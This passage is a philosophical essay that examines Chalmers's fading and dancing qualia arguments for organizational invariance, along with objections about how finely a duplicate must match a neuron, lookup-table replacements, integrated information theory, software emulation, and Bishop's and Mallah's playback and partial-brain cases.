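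They agree that it would be very implausible for Bob to undergo dancing qualia and report nothing, but they deny that Chalmers has shown that this would happen. They also avoid claiming that there are two people in the story, because they think any argument about how many there are would beg the question. Instead they ask whether the newly connected system would experience any change, and argue that it would not.

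One of their reasons concerns memory. To notice that an apple has changed colour, Bob has to compare how it looks now with how it looked before. Van Heuveln and colleagues think that people remember an experience by reconstructing it with some of the same mechanisms that produced it, rather than by retrieving a stored copy. SiliBob would have to use his silicon cortex to remember the red apple, so he would remember it as blue and notice no change.

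They support this with a more extreme case, in which flipping the switch destroys Bob's entire brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob would be exactly the same if CarboBob had never existed, so he could not detect that CarboBob used to see red. They think the same is true when only the cortex changes.

However, the example of a whole new brain is a poor guide to the original case, in which Chalmers kept the replaced region small because a larger replacement might create a new person. If surgeons replaced a small part of your visual cortex, you would presumably still be you, with the same memories, plans and headache as before. If so, your experience has changed, whether or not you experience the change. Chalmers needs only one person who has both experiences and cannot tell that they differ. So van Heuveln and colleagues are right that the argument depends on an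 assumption about personal identity, but the assumption is plausible, and making it explicit repairs the argument.

The point about memory is harder to dismiss because it explains why Dave would miss the change without supposing that he is irrational or inattentive. But a case in John Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* suggests a way around it. Hawthorne imagines two physically identical men, Fred and Twin Fred, who are each told that the colour on the right side of their visual field will change several times over the next five minutes without their noticing. Fred has been lied to and sees red throughout, while Twin Fred's right side switches between red and blue. At one point both men correctly judge that the left and right sides are the same colour. A minute later they make the same judgment, but Twin Fred is now wrong because his right side has turned blue. Each man forms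 his concepts of the two colours directly from his current experiences, yet even these fresh concepts do not reveal the difference.

Hawthorne uses the following case to criticize a theory about how people refer to their own experiences, but it also bears on the memory objection. Suppose Dave's switch controls only the circuit for the right half of his visual field, and he is looking at a plain red wall. After the flip, he sees red on the left and blue on the right, yet he judges that the wall looks the same colour all the way across. He does not need to remember anything to make this comparison, so faulty memory cannot explain his mistake. It is also hard to say that the two colour experiences belong to different people when they occur side by side in a single visual field.

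An opponent can still accept that Dave would be wrong about the wall. Hawthorne doubts that Twin Fred is possible, because it is far from clear that people could undergo such radical changes and still sincerely make comparisons that miss them. Chalmers rejects dancing qualia for a very similar reason.

### Circuits that drift apart

Aides, who raised the falling vase objection to the fading argument, questions whether Dave's brain would work as before once it had a switch in it. If chance plays some part in what neurons do, two circuits with the same organization and inputs could drift into different states and send out different signals. Each circuit might behave like a normal part of a brain, but switching rapidly between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. Aides compares this to alternating the frames of two slightly different videos made with the same program.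 Each video looks fine separately, but a viewer might easily notice something wrong with the combination.

If the two circuits are in different states when the switch is flipped, the brain with the switch would not be an exact functional isomorph of the original, and Dave might notice something. The surgeons could avoid this by matching the circuits' states just before each flip. They could also flip the switch only once, which would not create an alternating pattern. Even if Dave did notice a flicker, he would be noticing the mismatch between the circuits, not the change from red to blue. He would notice the same flicker if both circuits were made of neurons and both gave him an experience of red.

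### Which argument is stronger

In 1995, Chalmers thought dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia. Joe is permanently out of touch with his experience but undergoes no sudden change in it, whereas Dave would fail to notice a sudden, striking change even while paying attention to his experience. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had come to prefer the fading qualia argument by 2010.

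Several of the objections to dancing qualia do not apply to Joe, the subject of the fading qualia argument. He is wrong about what he is experiencing at a single moment, so the argument does not depend on his memory of earlier experiences, on whether flipping a switch has turned him into someone else, or on whether two circuits have diverged. But the fading argument alone does not rule out inverted qualia.

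## How exact a duplicate the argument needs

In both thought experiments, surgeons replace parts of a brain without changing its functional organization. But a replacement can preserve that organization at one level of detail while destroying it at another. Whether Robot could exist, and what its existence would prove, depends on which level the surgeons have to preserve.

### Choosing a grain

Chalmers requires only that the duplicate share the original's functional organization at a level of detail fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He usually uses the level of neurons, but he allows that a coarser level might be enough.

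Taken literally, this standard is easy to meet. Someone could describe Dave's whole brain as a single part with an enormous number of states, and list the behaviour and next state that follow from each combination of state and input. The description would determine exactly how Dave is disposed to behave, but leave out everything that happens between his neurons. Mogensen notes that surgeons might keep Dave's behavioural capacities the same by replacing pieces larger than a neuron, and that this would preserve his fine-grained organization as Chalmers defines it. They could also replace pieces smaller than a neuron.

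Organizational invariance implies more when duplicates are defined at a coarser grain. A molecule-by-molecule copy of a brain is also a region-by-region copy, but not every region-by-region copy matches the original molecule by molecule. More systems therefore count as duplicates at the coarser grain, and the principle implies that all of them share the original's experiences.

| Grain | What the duplicate has to match | Example of a replacement | Main difficulty |
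|---|---|---|---|
| Brain region | The signals entering and leaving the region | One device in place of the visual cortex | Systems that seem to lack experience may count as duplicates |
| Neuron | Everything each cell does to other cells | A silicon chip for each neuron | Cells affect one another in many ways besides firing |
| Molecule | The processes inside each cell as well | Perhaps only another living cell | Silicon may not count at all |

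### A visual cortex made from a table

Suppose surgeons remove Dave's entire visual cortex and install a device that receives the same signals and sends the same signals to the rest of his brain. The device can work in any way. In the most extreme case it is a lookup table, which pairs every possible sequence of incoming signals with the right outgoing signal. The device keeps a record of the signals it has received and sends out the signal listed for that sequence.

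The table for the toy system of three relays, A, B and C, would need only four entries, because the system's output is on exactly when its input was on both three and four steps earlier. One of the entries would be "on". A device that stores the last four inputs and uses this table responds to the button just as the relays do, but no part of it comes on when C would have.

A table for the visual cortex would be absurdly large. Suppose only ten nerve fibres led into the cortex, and each either fired or did not in any given millisecond. After 27 milliseconds there would be 2²⁷⁰ possible input sequences, or about 10⁸¹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each eye actually has about a million fibres leading out of it.

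But the reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the table. The rest of Dave's brain receives exactly the signals that his visual cortex would have sent, so he still judges that he sees the red shirts. He can hear the crowd, so he is conscious, and he can reason as well as before. If the table gave him no visual experience, he would be conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he seemed to see. Chalmers finds that incredible in Joe's case, so he should find it incredible in Dave's too, and conclude that Dave sees as vividly with the table as he did before. The dancing qualia argument, with a switch between the cortex and the table, would lead to the same conclusion.

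Many people will think that the argument has now proved too much. The table finds an entry in the same way whatever Dave is looking at, without analysing edges or comparing colours. Philosophers have long used a similar machine, called Blockhead, as an example of intelligent behaviour without a mind. It is named after Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic list of sensible conversations.

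A defender might answer that organizational invariance does not apply to the table, because the table does not share the visual cortex's organization at the level of neurons. This is true, but organizational invariance is the conclusion of the argument. The reasoning behind it relies on the rest of the brain receiving the same signals as before, and those signals are the same whether they come from a table or from millions of chips. If the reasoning fails for the table, the defender has to explain why it works for the chips.

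The fading argument needs small steps, but this does not rule out the table, because the surgeons could install it gradually instead of in one go. They could first replace each neuron with a chip, then replace each pair of neighbouring chips with one device that has a table for the pair, then merge those devices in turn. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals at every stage. Chalmers himself suggests that surgeons could replace the small area responsible for colour all at once.

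The defender could also say that the table is physically impossible. Chalmers's principle concerns what the laws of nature allow, and they do not allow a table bigger than the universe. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, likewise argues that people misdescribe Blockhead as having the right functional organization, when nothing built that way could have it. But the difficulty does not require a complete table. A table for a small cluster of neurons might be manageable, and a cleverly designed device might compute the right signals by a shortcut that the brain does not use. A defender who dismisses the table because nobody could build it would also struggle to object when opponents dismiss silicon neurons for the same reason.

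The remaining option is to accept that Dave would see perfectly well. This is less strange than it sounds if visual experience depends mainly on what the rest of the brain does with signals from the visual cortex, such as attending to them, remembering them and forming judgments about them. Any replacement that reliably supplied those signals would then be enough. But this answer relies on a particular theory of where in the brain experience arises, and Chalmers's argument was not supposed to need one. It also becomes harder to apply as the surgeons replace more regions, because less of the brain remains to receive the signals.

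The table does not refute the argument, since a defender can accept the consequence. But anyone who is sure that a table could not support visual experience has reason to doubt Chalmers's premise about self-knowledge, because they already believe that a rational person could be wrong about a whole sense.

### What a silicon neuron would have to do

Chalmers avoids relying on such devices by having the surgeons replace one neuron at a time with a chip that performs "precisely the same local function". On a simple picture of the brain, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, if the total passes a threshold. If that were all a neuron did, the chip would be easy to build.

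Real neurons affect one another in many other ways. Some cells, including many in the retina, send signals through smooth changes in voltage, without spikes. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, can also act partly on their own. According to Cao, a spike confined to one dendrite can release chemical signals nearby but rarely affects the rest of the cell. A chip that copied only the neuron's main output would miss these signals.

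Other signals do not travel along any particular connection. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the example of nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes. He thinks a silicon replacement would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an infeasible number of places. Dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain. Active neurons create electrical fields that can slightly change the timing of their neighbours' firing.

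Nitric oxide complicates the step in which Chalmers's surgeons remove the chemical converters between neighbouring chips, because the gas from a living neuron spreads past the edge of a patch of silicon. In the original brain, it would have reached neurons deep inside the area the patch now fills, and some of it would have passed through to the cells on the other side, which are still living. The surgeons would have to keep some chemical sensors inside the patch, or measure the gas at its edges and calculate where it would have gone.

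A duplicate would also have to reproduce the effects of glial cells. Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly controlled startle responses in fruit flies. Blood flow can influence neurons too.

Neurons also change as they work. A chip might respond to every signal today exactly as the neuron would have, but if it does not strengthen and weaken its connections in the same way, it will respond differently tomorrow. Cao therefore counts a neuron's changes to its own state as part of its output.

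The surgeons may not need to copy all of this, however. The dancing qualia argument only requires Dave to look at a red shirt for a few seconds while somebody flips his switch, so a chip that matches his neurons for those seconds is good enough, even if it never learns anything. Cao allows that one might ignore such long-term changes when copying a brain for a few hundred milliseconds, but she adds that some forms of self-modification could matter even over short periods, for example by keeping a circuit stable.

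### Copies of single neurons

Researchers have begun to measure how hard it is to copy a neuron's electrical behaviour. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. They needed a network with five to eight layers to predict its firing to the millisecond. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

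This result counts against the simple picture of a neuron as a switch with a threshold. It gives Chalmers fairly good support, because a network running on an ordinary computer reproduced the complicated firing pattern without simulating the molecules that produced it. But the network copied only the cell's electrical inputs and outputs, not its release of nitric oxide or its growth.

Electronic neurons have also worked alongside living ones. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to nerve cells from the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. The cells had lost their normal rhythm, and the electronic neuron restored it. In 2025, Shuai Fu and colleagues described an artificial neuron that matched biological neurons in voltage and energy use. They connected it to living cells, and it processed the cells' signals in real time. Neither device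 did everything a neuron does, but restoring the lobster cells' rhythm evidently did not require that.

Whole-brain models have used much cruder parts. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, using a map of a real brain's connections. They gave every neuron the same simple threshold rule, yet the model correctly predicted which neurons would respond to tastes and help to start feeding. A wiring map does not show everything each neuron does, however. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections and building the model as separate requirements.

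These results suggest that some functions survive drastic simplification, but they leave open whether all the functions relevant to human experience would. A fly model can predict feeding correctly while getting much else wrong, whereas Chalmers's argument requires chips that make no errors that would affect Dave's behaviour.

### If only a neuron can do a neuron's job

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that silicon could never meet this standard. Inside a living cell, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. An animal's information processing is bound up with its metabolism, whereas a computer processes information without any metabolism. He concludes that animals and computers can share only coarse-grained functions.

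A living system changes how it responds just by responding. Engineers, however, try to make computers that change as little as possible through use, except where a program requires it, because a calculator, for example, should give the same answer to the same problem each time.

Godfrey-Smith also points out that behaviour itself has a grain. Two people can both say "bright red" but differ in their timing, or in how much they vary when they say it again. He argues that as surgeons replace neurons with silicon, the patient's brain will work more and more differently, and the patient will therefore behave more and more differently too. If so, nobody along the series after Dave is an exact functional isomorph of him. He thinks the dancing qualia argument fails for the same reason, because switching between the two controllers would cause sudden changes in thought and behaviour at some grain.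 (He describes a switch between the whole brain and a backup controller, whereas Chalmers switches only a small circuit, but the objection applies to both.)

On his view, the patient's behaviour changes because of internal changes, and those internal changes, rather than the behaviour, could make the difference to experience.

Cao reaches a similar conclusion by considering evolution. As brains evolved, existing parts took on additional functions, so the parts came to depend on one another in ways that are now hard to undo. ATP, for example, carries energy inside cells, but brain cells also use it as a signal. A chip that ran on a battery instead of ATP would have power but lack one means of communication.

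Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, disputes this picture of metabolism, arguing that Godfrey-Smith's project fails largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules. If a cell's energy supply is sufficiently separate from its signalling, engineers could perhaps replace one without disturbing the other. The separation is not complete, because cells use ATP both as a source of energy and as a signal, but engineers could give the chip a supply of ATP to release at the right moments.

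*Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts Godfrey-Smith's fine-grained criteria for the sake of argument and replies that some existing machines meet them. Its main example is the Brownian computer, which computes using the random motion of molecules and so resembles metabolism in its scale, surroundings and reliance on chance. Ruling out conventional chips would therefore not show that only organisms can be conscious.

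### A true principle about very few things

If Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right that nothing made of silicon can do everything a neuron does, organizational invariance could still be true. It is only the claim that if a system has the same functional organization as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences, and this can be true even if no silicon system meets the condition. But it would then give no one a reason to expect a conscious silicon brain.

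Cao says that her argument is compatible with invariance. The impossibility of silicon duplicates would not show that experience depends on neural material as such, and she illustrates this with the brain's pinkish-grey colour, which is not one of its functions. Probably no set of materials looks green and does everything a brain does, so a green duplicate of a brain is probably impossible too, but this does not show that consciousness depends on being pinkish-grey.

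Godfrey-Smith likewise describes his view as a kind of functionalism, in which the functions that matter are finer-grained than people usually suppose. He could accept organizational invariance at a fine enough grain. He would then agree with Chalmers that Robot would be conscious if it existed, but disagree about whether it could exist.

Chalmers responds to the objections that what neurons do is uncomputable and that the surgery is merely impractical. There is a possibility between these two: everything that happens in a neuron might be computable in theory, while the laws of nature rule out a computer that does it fast enough in the space available. Cao points out that simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computation. Speed matters because a chip that took a minute over each spike would be useless to the neurons around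 it. Chalmers's suggestion that gradual replacement would still work between some other pair of systems does not help if no silicon device could ever keep up with a living cell. His better reply is that a chip need only reproduce a neuron's effects on other cells. Beniaguev and his colleagues predicted spikes without calculating what any protein was doing.

### Joe with imperfect chips

Joe's mistake might be hard to believe even if he is not an exact duplicate of Dave. Suppose his chips are slightly inaccurate, so that he says "bright red" twenty milliseconds later than Dave and in a slightly different tone of voice. He is no longer Dave's functional isomorph at a fine grain, but if his experience has faded, he is just as wrong about it as an exact duplicate would be.

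Godfrey-Smith therefore needs larger differences than he can be confident about. Joe would have to notice that his experience was fading, begin to reason badly, or stop functioning altogether. Any of these might happen, since small errors in fifty billion chips could easily add up to a seizure. But even if Joe must behave differently "at some level of grain", he might still be able to hold a sensible conversation about basketball.

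Everyday experience suggests that small differences in how neurons work need not matter much. Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical signal that acts throughout the brain, yet people still see tomatoes as red after a cup of coffee. An opponent can fairly answer that coffee changes a few things slightly, while a chip would change almost everything about a cell except its effects on other cells.

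Seth objects to the method because it is hard to learn about the actual world by "just imagining" a silicon brain that the laws of nature probably rule out. Physicists can learn from imaginary planes without friction because they know what happens on real planes as friction decreases. The comparison with Joe works only if something similar is true of brains, so that a nearly perfect set of chips would leave a person nearly as rational as before. Nobody knows whether it would. Seth says that objections of this kind challenge the assumption that consciousness in silicon must be possible, but do not disprove that it is possible.

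His own evidence does not rule out replacing a neuron with a chip. He cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, according to which some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, and he infers that spiking cannot be separated from metabolism. But a chip would not need that protection. It would only need to fire when the neuron would have fired. The chip would have to be more complicated, because it would have to track how much of these chemicals the neuron would have accumulated.

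Relying on imperfect duplicates creates two problems for Chalmers, though. If Joe only has to be rational and sincere, and need not match Dave neuron by neuron, then the man with a lookup table for a visual cortex qualifies as well. And while an imperfect Robot might have experiences roughly like Dave's, the argument would no longer show that they were exactly the same.

### Roles and what fills them

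Block has claimed that chips could not do a neuron's job, but he also has a separate objection. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from whatever physically fills it. Something is fragile, for example, if it breaks when struck. Glass is fragile because its molecules lack a regular arrangement, and cast iron is fragile because it contains tiny cracks.

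Block thinks consciousness may depend on what fills the roles in a brain as well as on the roles themselves. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, he suggests that consciousness may require the "subcomputational" biological processes that underlie the brain's computations, and he pays particular attention to the brain's chemistry. If he is right, a chip could perform every computation that a neuron performs and still lack something necessary for consciousness.

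Whether this contradicts organizational invariance depends again on the grain. The chemical processes Block has in mind have their own causes and effects, which a fine enough description of the brain's organization would include. According to the blog post, he admits that it is debatable whether the underlying processes are computational too, but replies that anyone who keeps going down will eventually reach something that is not. But a process can have a function without being a computation. Digestion, for example, is not a computation, yet an artificial stomach could do it. Block disagrees with Chalmers about invariance itself only if he thinks two systems could match at every grain that affects thought and behaviour and still differ in experience.

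The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a difficulty for anyone who does think something like that. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he imagines two systems that both learn, use language, cooperate and make long-term plans, although only one is conscious. He allows that this is possible, but consciousness would then make no difference to any of the abilities people normally associate with it. He thinks a view with this consequence needs a positive argument. Block can reply that whether a system is conscious may depend on the mechanism behind these abilities, just as two equally fragile objects can break for different reasons.

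Even if the neuron replacement argument failed completely, other routes to conscious machines would remain. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), agree with Godfrey-Smith and Cao that silicon probably cannot duplicate a neuron's functions closely enough. They think this may well restrict humanlike experience to brains very like ours, but it tells us little about whether something quite unlike a human could have very different experiences.

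Schwitzgebel and Pober argue from the likely variety of life on other planets that materials unlike those in our brains could support consciousness. They estimate, very cautiously in their view, that at least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation exist over the history of the observable universe. These species probably differ in their chemistry, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if only those with our chemistry were conscious. This argument does not depend on copying anybody's brain, but it does not show that silicon chips could support consciousness. Pober would assume that current chips cannot until somebody gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel would leave the question open.

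## From silicon neurons to an emulation in software

Suppose that silicon chips can do everything neurons do, and that Robot, with a chip in place of each of Dave's neurons, has all of Dave's experiences. Robot is still not a brain emulation, because it contains a hundred billion chips that all work at once. An emulation would normally run on far fewer processors, each computing the states of many neurons in turn, and the neurons would exist only as numbers in memory. Someone who accepts that Robot is conscious can therefore doubt that an emulation would be.

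### Merging the chips

Continuing the series past Robot is one way to address this doubt. Each chip already computes what a neuron would have done, so engineers could first replace it with a small general-purpose processor that runs a program for that neuron. Next they could replace two neighbouring processors with one that works twice as fast. It would store each neuron's state, update the first neuron, update the second, and repeat. The engineers could keep merging processors in pairs until, after 37 rounds of halving, a single processor updated every neuron.

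In practice they would stop much earlier. If every neuron needs an update each millisecond, a single processor would have to make a hundred trillion updates a second to keep pace with a living brain. Light travels about three thousandths of a millimetre in the time available for each update. A real emulation would use many processors or run slowly, and running slowly raises the gap about speed that Chalmers concedes in his argument. But the philosophical question arises as soon as two neurons share a processor.

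Chalmers describes a similar merger with people instead of processors. It begins after homunculi (tiny people, or people of normal size working by radio) have replaced all the neurons, as in his version of Block's nation. The homunculi then "double up", so that one takes over another's work and keeps a written record of the state of each neuron it is responsible for. Eventually a single homunculus does all the work, using an enormous stack of paper. This arrangement is close to Searle's Chinese room, especially the version in which the program simulates a Chinese speaker's nerve firings.

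According to Chalmers, the same arguments suggest that this system has experiences if the original causal organization survives among the marks on paper. The homunculus itself would not have those experiences. Chalmers calls it "a sort of causal facilitator" that allows one mark to affect another.

The condition about causal organization excludes a diary of what Dave's neurons did, just as it excluded the film of the relays. The homunculus's records meet the condition because changing a mark would change which marks the homunculus writes later.

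### Four neurons in memory

A small example with four neurons, W, X, Y and Z, shows which dependencies survive on a shared processor. W fires one step after Z. X and Y each fire one step after W. Z fires one step after X and Y fire together. If W alone fires at step 0, X and Y fire at step 1, Z fires at step 2, W fires again at step 3, and the cycle repeats until something disturbs it.

An emulation of these neurons can use four memory cells, each holding 1 if its neuron is firing and 0 if not. It can use four spare cells for the next step. In each round, the processor works out the next states of W, X, Y and Z in that order and writes them in the spare cells. It then copies the spare cells into the main ones.

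The spare cells prevent an error. At step 0 only W is firing. Without spare cells, the processor would first set W's cell to 0, because Z is silent. When it reached X and Y, it would read a 0 for W and leave them silent too, and the cycle would stop.

One can test whether the cells affect one another as the neurons do by changing a cell and seeing what happens next. At step 1, X and Y are firing and the other two are silent.

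| Change at step 1 | Result among the neurons | Result among the memory cells |
|---|---|---|
| Y is silent | Z stays silent at step 2 | Z's cell holds 0 at step 2 |
| Z fires as well | W fires at step 2 | W's cell holds 1 at step 2 |
| W fires as well | X and Y fire again at step 2 | X's and Y's cells hold 1 at step 2 |
| Z's cell changes to 1 after the processor has dealt with W | No counterpart, because all four neurons respond at once | None, because the processor soon overwrites the cell |
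| The processor breaks | No counterpart, because the neurons share no such part | All four cells stop changing |

The first three rows show that the rules for the neurons also hold for the memory cells, as long as the change comes between rounds. The last two show that the cells affect one another by a different route. Neuron W acts on X through its own connection, whereas W's cell acts on X's only while the right program is running, and only through the processor, which also carries every other influence in the system.

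Chalmers's definition of functional organization seems to allow this. It requires physical parts whose causal dependencies match the rules, but not a separate wire for each dependency. On this reading, the memory cells are the parts, and the processor is a facilitator like the homunculus.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) take a similar view of a system with two parts. They count memory cells as the parts if the cells are stable, physical processes connect them, and changing one affects the later states in the right way. They do not claim that any existing computer meets these conditions for a whole brain.

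Kanai and Ma's account has an awkward consequence. They reject an "unfolded" copy of their system, which computes every step in a fresh set of components, because no single component plays the role of one variable throughout. But a programmer could speed up the four-neuron emulation by skipping the copying and alternating which of the two sets of cells is current. W would then be in one cell on even steps and in another on odd steps. Taken strictly, their condition would make this a different organization, and it is hard to believe that a person's experience could depend on whether a program copies its results. They could answer that "whichever cell is current" is a real part of the system, but they would then have to explain why the unfolded copy has no such parts.

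### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory provides a detailed case against the merger. The theory assumes that every experience has certain features, such as being a single whole with definite borders, and that a conscious physical system must have corresponding features. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that, on this theory, a conscious system must have causal power over itself as a whole. To measure this power, one works out how each possible state of the system would affect its next state, then divides the system where the division matters least and calculates how much difference the division makes. If it makes none, the system as a whole has no experience.

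Systems that do the same job can differ in this respect. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives the example of three circuits, each with three on-off units, that could open a tollbooth gate after counting eight coins. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, two of them are integrated wholes, although one has a simpler causal structure than the other, and the third splits into two smaller systems. Influence can also fail to be integrated in an ordinary binary counter. The lowest digit flips with every coin, whatever the higher digits are, so it affects them but they never affect it.

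The tollbooth circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs, but their units depend on one another in different ways, so they are not counterexamples to organizational invariance. A computer simulation is a harder case because it can keep a separate record of every unit it simulates.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to small systems and to a basic computer that simulated them. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes four logic gates that form an integrated whole. A computer built from 117 gates can do everything the four gates do, but it has no integrated information as a whole. Small groups of its gates do have some, but their causal structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour,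 possibly by simulating every neuron, without having the person's experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, call this "doing without being".

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had already claimed that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". The journal version compares this with simulating a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison works only if consciousness is a physical power like mass. Some other things can be reproduced in a simulation, such as addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform.

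Under the theory, a system made of silicon could be conscious. According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), one candidate is a neuromorphic computer, built from physical elements that resemble neurons. Robot might therefore be conscious if its chips were connected in the same way as Dave's neurons. However, Marshall and colleagues say that the units of a conscious system must themselves be integrated, so a chip that was really a tiny conventional computer might not qualify. Under the theory, then, consciousness could survive the replacement of neurons with suitable chips, but not the next step, in which a shared processor replaces those chips.

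Chalmers's reasoning applies to this step too. Suppose engineers merge only the chips in Robot's visual cortex. As with the lookup table, the rest of the system receives the same signals, so Robot's judgments stay the same. According to the theory, Robot has lost the causal structure that supported its visual experience. But the chips responsible for hearing and judgment are still in place and connected as before, so Robot is presumably still conscious. It is then a conscious, rational, attentive system that is wrong about everything it seems to see. The engineers could also keep the old chips as a backup and switch between the two circuits, making Robot's visual experience come and go without Robot noticing.

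Tononi and Boly hold that the meaning of an experience is the same as its feeling. On this view, a finished emulation would have no meaningful thoughts, and therefore no mistaken ones. The view does not help with the half-merged Robot, because its remaining chips can still support the thought that it sees red.

Defenders of the theory could accept that Robot is mistaken. They already hold that what a system does is a poor guide to what it experiences, and they have a more principled place to draw the line than someone who just prefers neurons to chips. But their theory doesn't make Robot's mistake any less strange.

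Kanai and Ma question how the theory analyses the computer. They argue that treating the pieces of hardware as the units is a choice made from outside, and that the system's own units might be combinations of those pieces. According to the theory, a system can be conscious only at the level of detail at which it is most integrated. Kanai and Ma leave open whether it could be conscious at several levels, in which case an emulation might have experience whatever its individual gates were doing.

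The four-neuron example shows a difficulty with this reply. W's memory cell can do nothing without the processor, so a unit for W that could act on X would have to include the processor, as would the units for X, Y and Z. Four units that share most of their hardware are not obviously equivalent to four neurons. However, that only matters if consciousness requires separate hardware for each neuron's influence, and the calculation about the 117 gates cannot establish that it does. The calculation shows what follows from the theory's assumptions, which someone who finds Robot's mistake incredible has a reason to doubt.

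### Playing back a recording

A critic can also extend the series in a direction Chalmers does not want, as Mark Bishop did in 2002 in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* describes the procedure, which starts with a conscious brain already made of artificial parts. Engineers replace these parts one at a time with devices that ignore their inputs and go through a fixed sequence of states.

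In the four-neuron example, Z fires at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on. A timer that goes off at those steps can replace it, and W, X and Y will fire as before. The engineers can then replace W, X and Y with timers in turn. The pattern of firing never changes, but the dependencies between the neurons disappear. The four neurons had five connections. Z's timer takes no input from X or Y, which leaves three working connections. W's timer takes no input from Z, which leaves two, and after the last replacement there are none.

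If the fading argument shows that experience survives the move from neurons to chips, it seems to show that experience survives this replacement too. At every stage the remaining parts receive their usual signals, so nobody notices a change. The finished system would then be conscious, although it is only a collection of timers. Bishop concludes that what a system would have done in other circumstances cannot matter to consciousness.

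This would be a serious problem for computational theories of consciousness. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, and someone could label them as the steps of almost any computation. The usual reason for excluding the rock is that it would not have responded correctly to different inputs. If facts about what a system would have done don't count, it is hard to say why a computer performs a particular computation and a rock does not.

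In a reply that Mallah quotes, Chalmers describes Bishop's procedure as removing unused state-transitions one at a time. For example, X and Y always fire together in this run, so the emulation never uses its rule for what Z does when only one of them fires. A programmer could delete that rule without affecting the run. Chalmers argues that removing all the unused transitions leaves a "wind-up" system, which can produce only one run, and plausibly destroys the system's beliefs along the way. The fading argument would then not apply, because it depends on beliefs staying the same.

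This reply works well for the end of the series. A collection of timers could not have answered a different question or noticed a different shirt, so it has no beliefs in any ordinary sense. Mallah finds the reply less adequate for the middle. Suppose playback devices replace only Dave's visual cortex and leave the areas responsible for his beliefs intact. He still believes he can see, so if the recording gives him no visual experience, he is wrong about an entire sense.

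Chalmers could respond that this version of Dave has a serious functional defect. If a player changed into a blue shirt, Dave would keep judging it to be red until the recording ended. Joe has no such defect. Neither does the man with a lookup table for a visual cortex, because his table gives the right response to every input. Chalmers limits his premise to beings with no functional pathology, so he can consistently exclude Dave here. But there is nothing wrong with Dave's reasoning, and on this occasion the shirts are red. If he can be so badly mistaken just because of how he would have responded to a different shirt, then a person can be wrong without noticing and still be rational.

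Mallah adds that an opponent could copy Chalmers's reply and claim that silicon gradually destroys beliefs while leaving behaviour unchanged. The two cases are not quite parallel, because playback removes abilities that nearly everyone associates with belief, such as changing one's mind when the facts change, while silicon preserves them.

Engineers could restore the missing dependencies without changing what happens, which raises a further problem. They could attach a spare copy of Z to its timer, ready to take over if X or Y ever departed from the recording. The spare would do nothing on this run, but Z's position would again depend on X and Y. It seems odd that a device that never switches on could bring back lost experience. Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia.

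Kanai and Ma answer that idle machinery does not count, because the part that carries a dependency must also help to produce what actually happens. Memory cells meet this condition, because the processor reads and rewrites them in every round. A silent neuron can also meet it, if its firing would change how other neurons behave and its silence helps keep them quiet. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, integrated information theory also counts inactive elements. The theory would also deny that the timers form a conscious whole, because none of them affects any other.

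### The partial brain

Mallah thinks the playback devices are a distraction. He imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them, and supplying the remaining parts with exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. As the brain gets smaller, its consciousness cannot stay the same. Mallah thinks the amount of it would decrease gradually rather than drop suddenly to zero, though what remained might be as vivid as before.

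He illustrates this with mental arithmetic. A person adds 23 and 45 to get 68, and is aware that there was nothing to carry. If the part of the brain that deals with the second digits is removed, the rest adds 2 and 4 to get 6 and receives signals that there is nothing to carry. It believes that it has added two two-digit numbers. It doesn't know that 3 and 5 made 8, and it can't discover that anything is missing.

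If the surgeons remove the visual system but leave the part responsible for beliefs about experience, the partial brain will believe that it can see. Mallah concludes that a conscious system can be wrong about its experience. He is a functionalist, and he uses the argument against Bishop. He argues that a playback device contributes no more to consciousness than a gap with the right signals at its edges, so consciousness shrinks along Bishop's series and is gone by the end.

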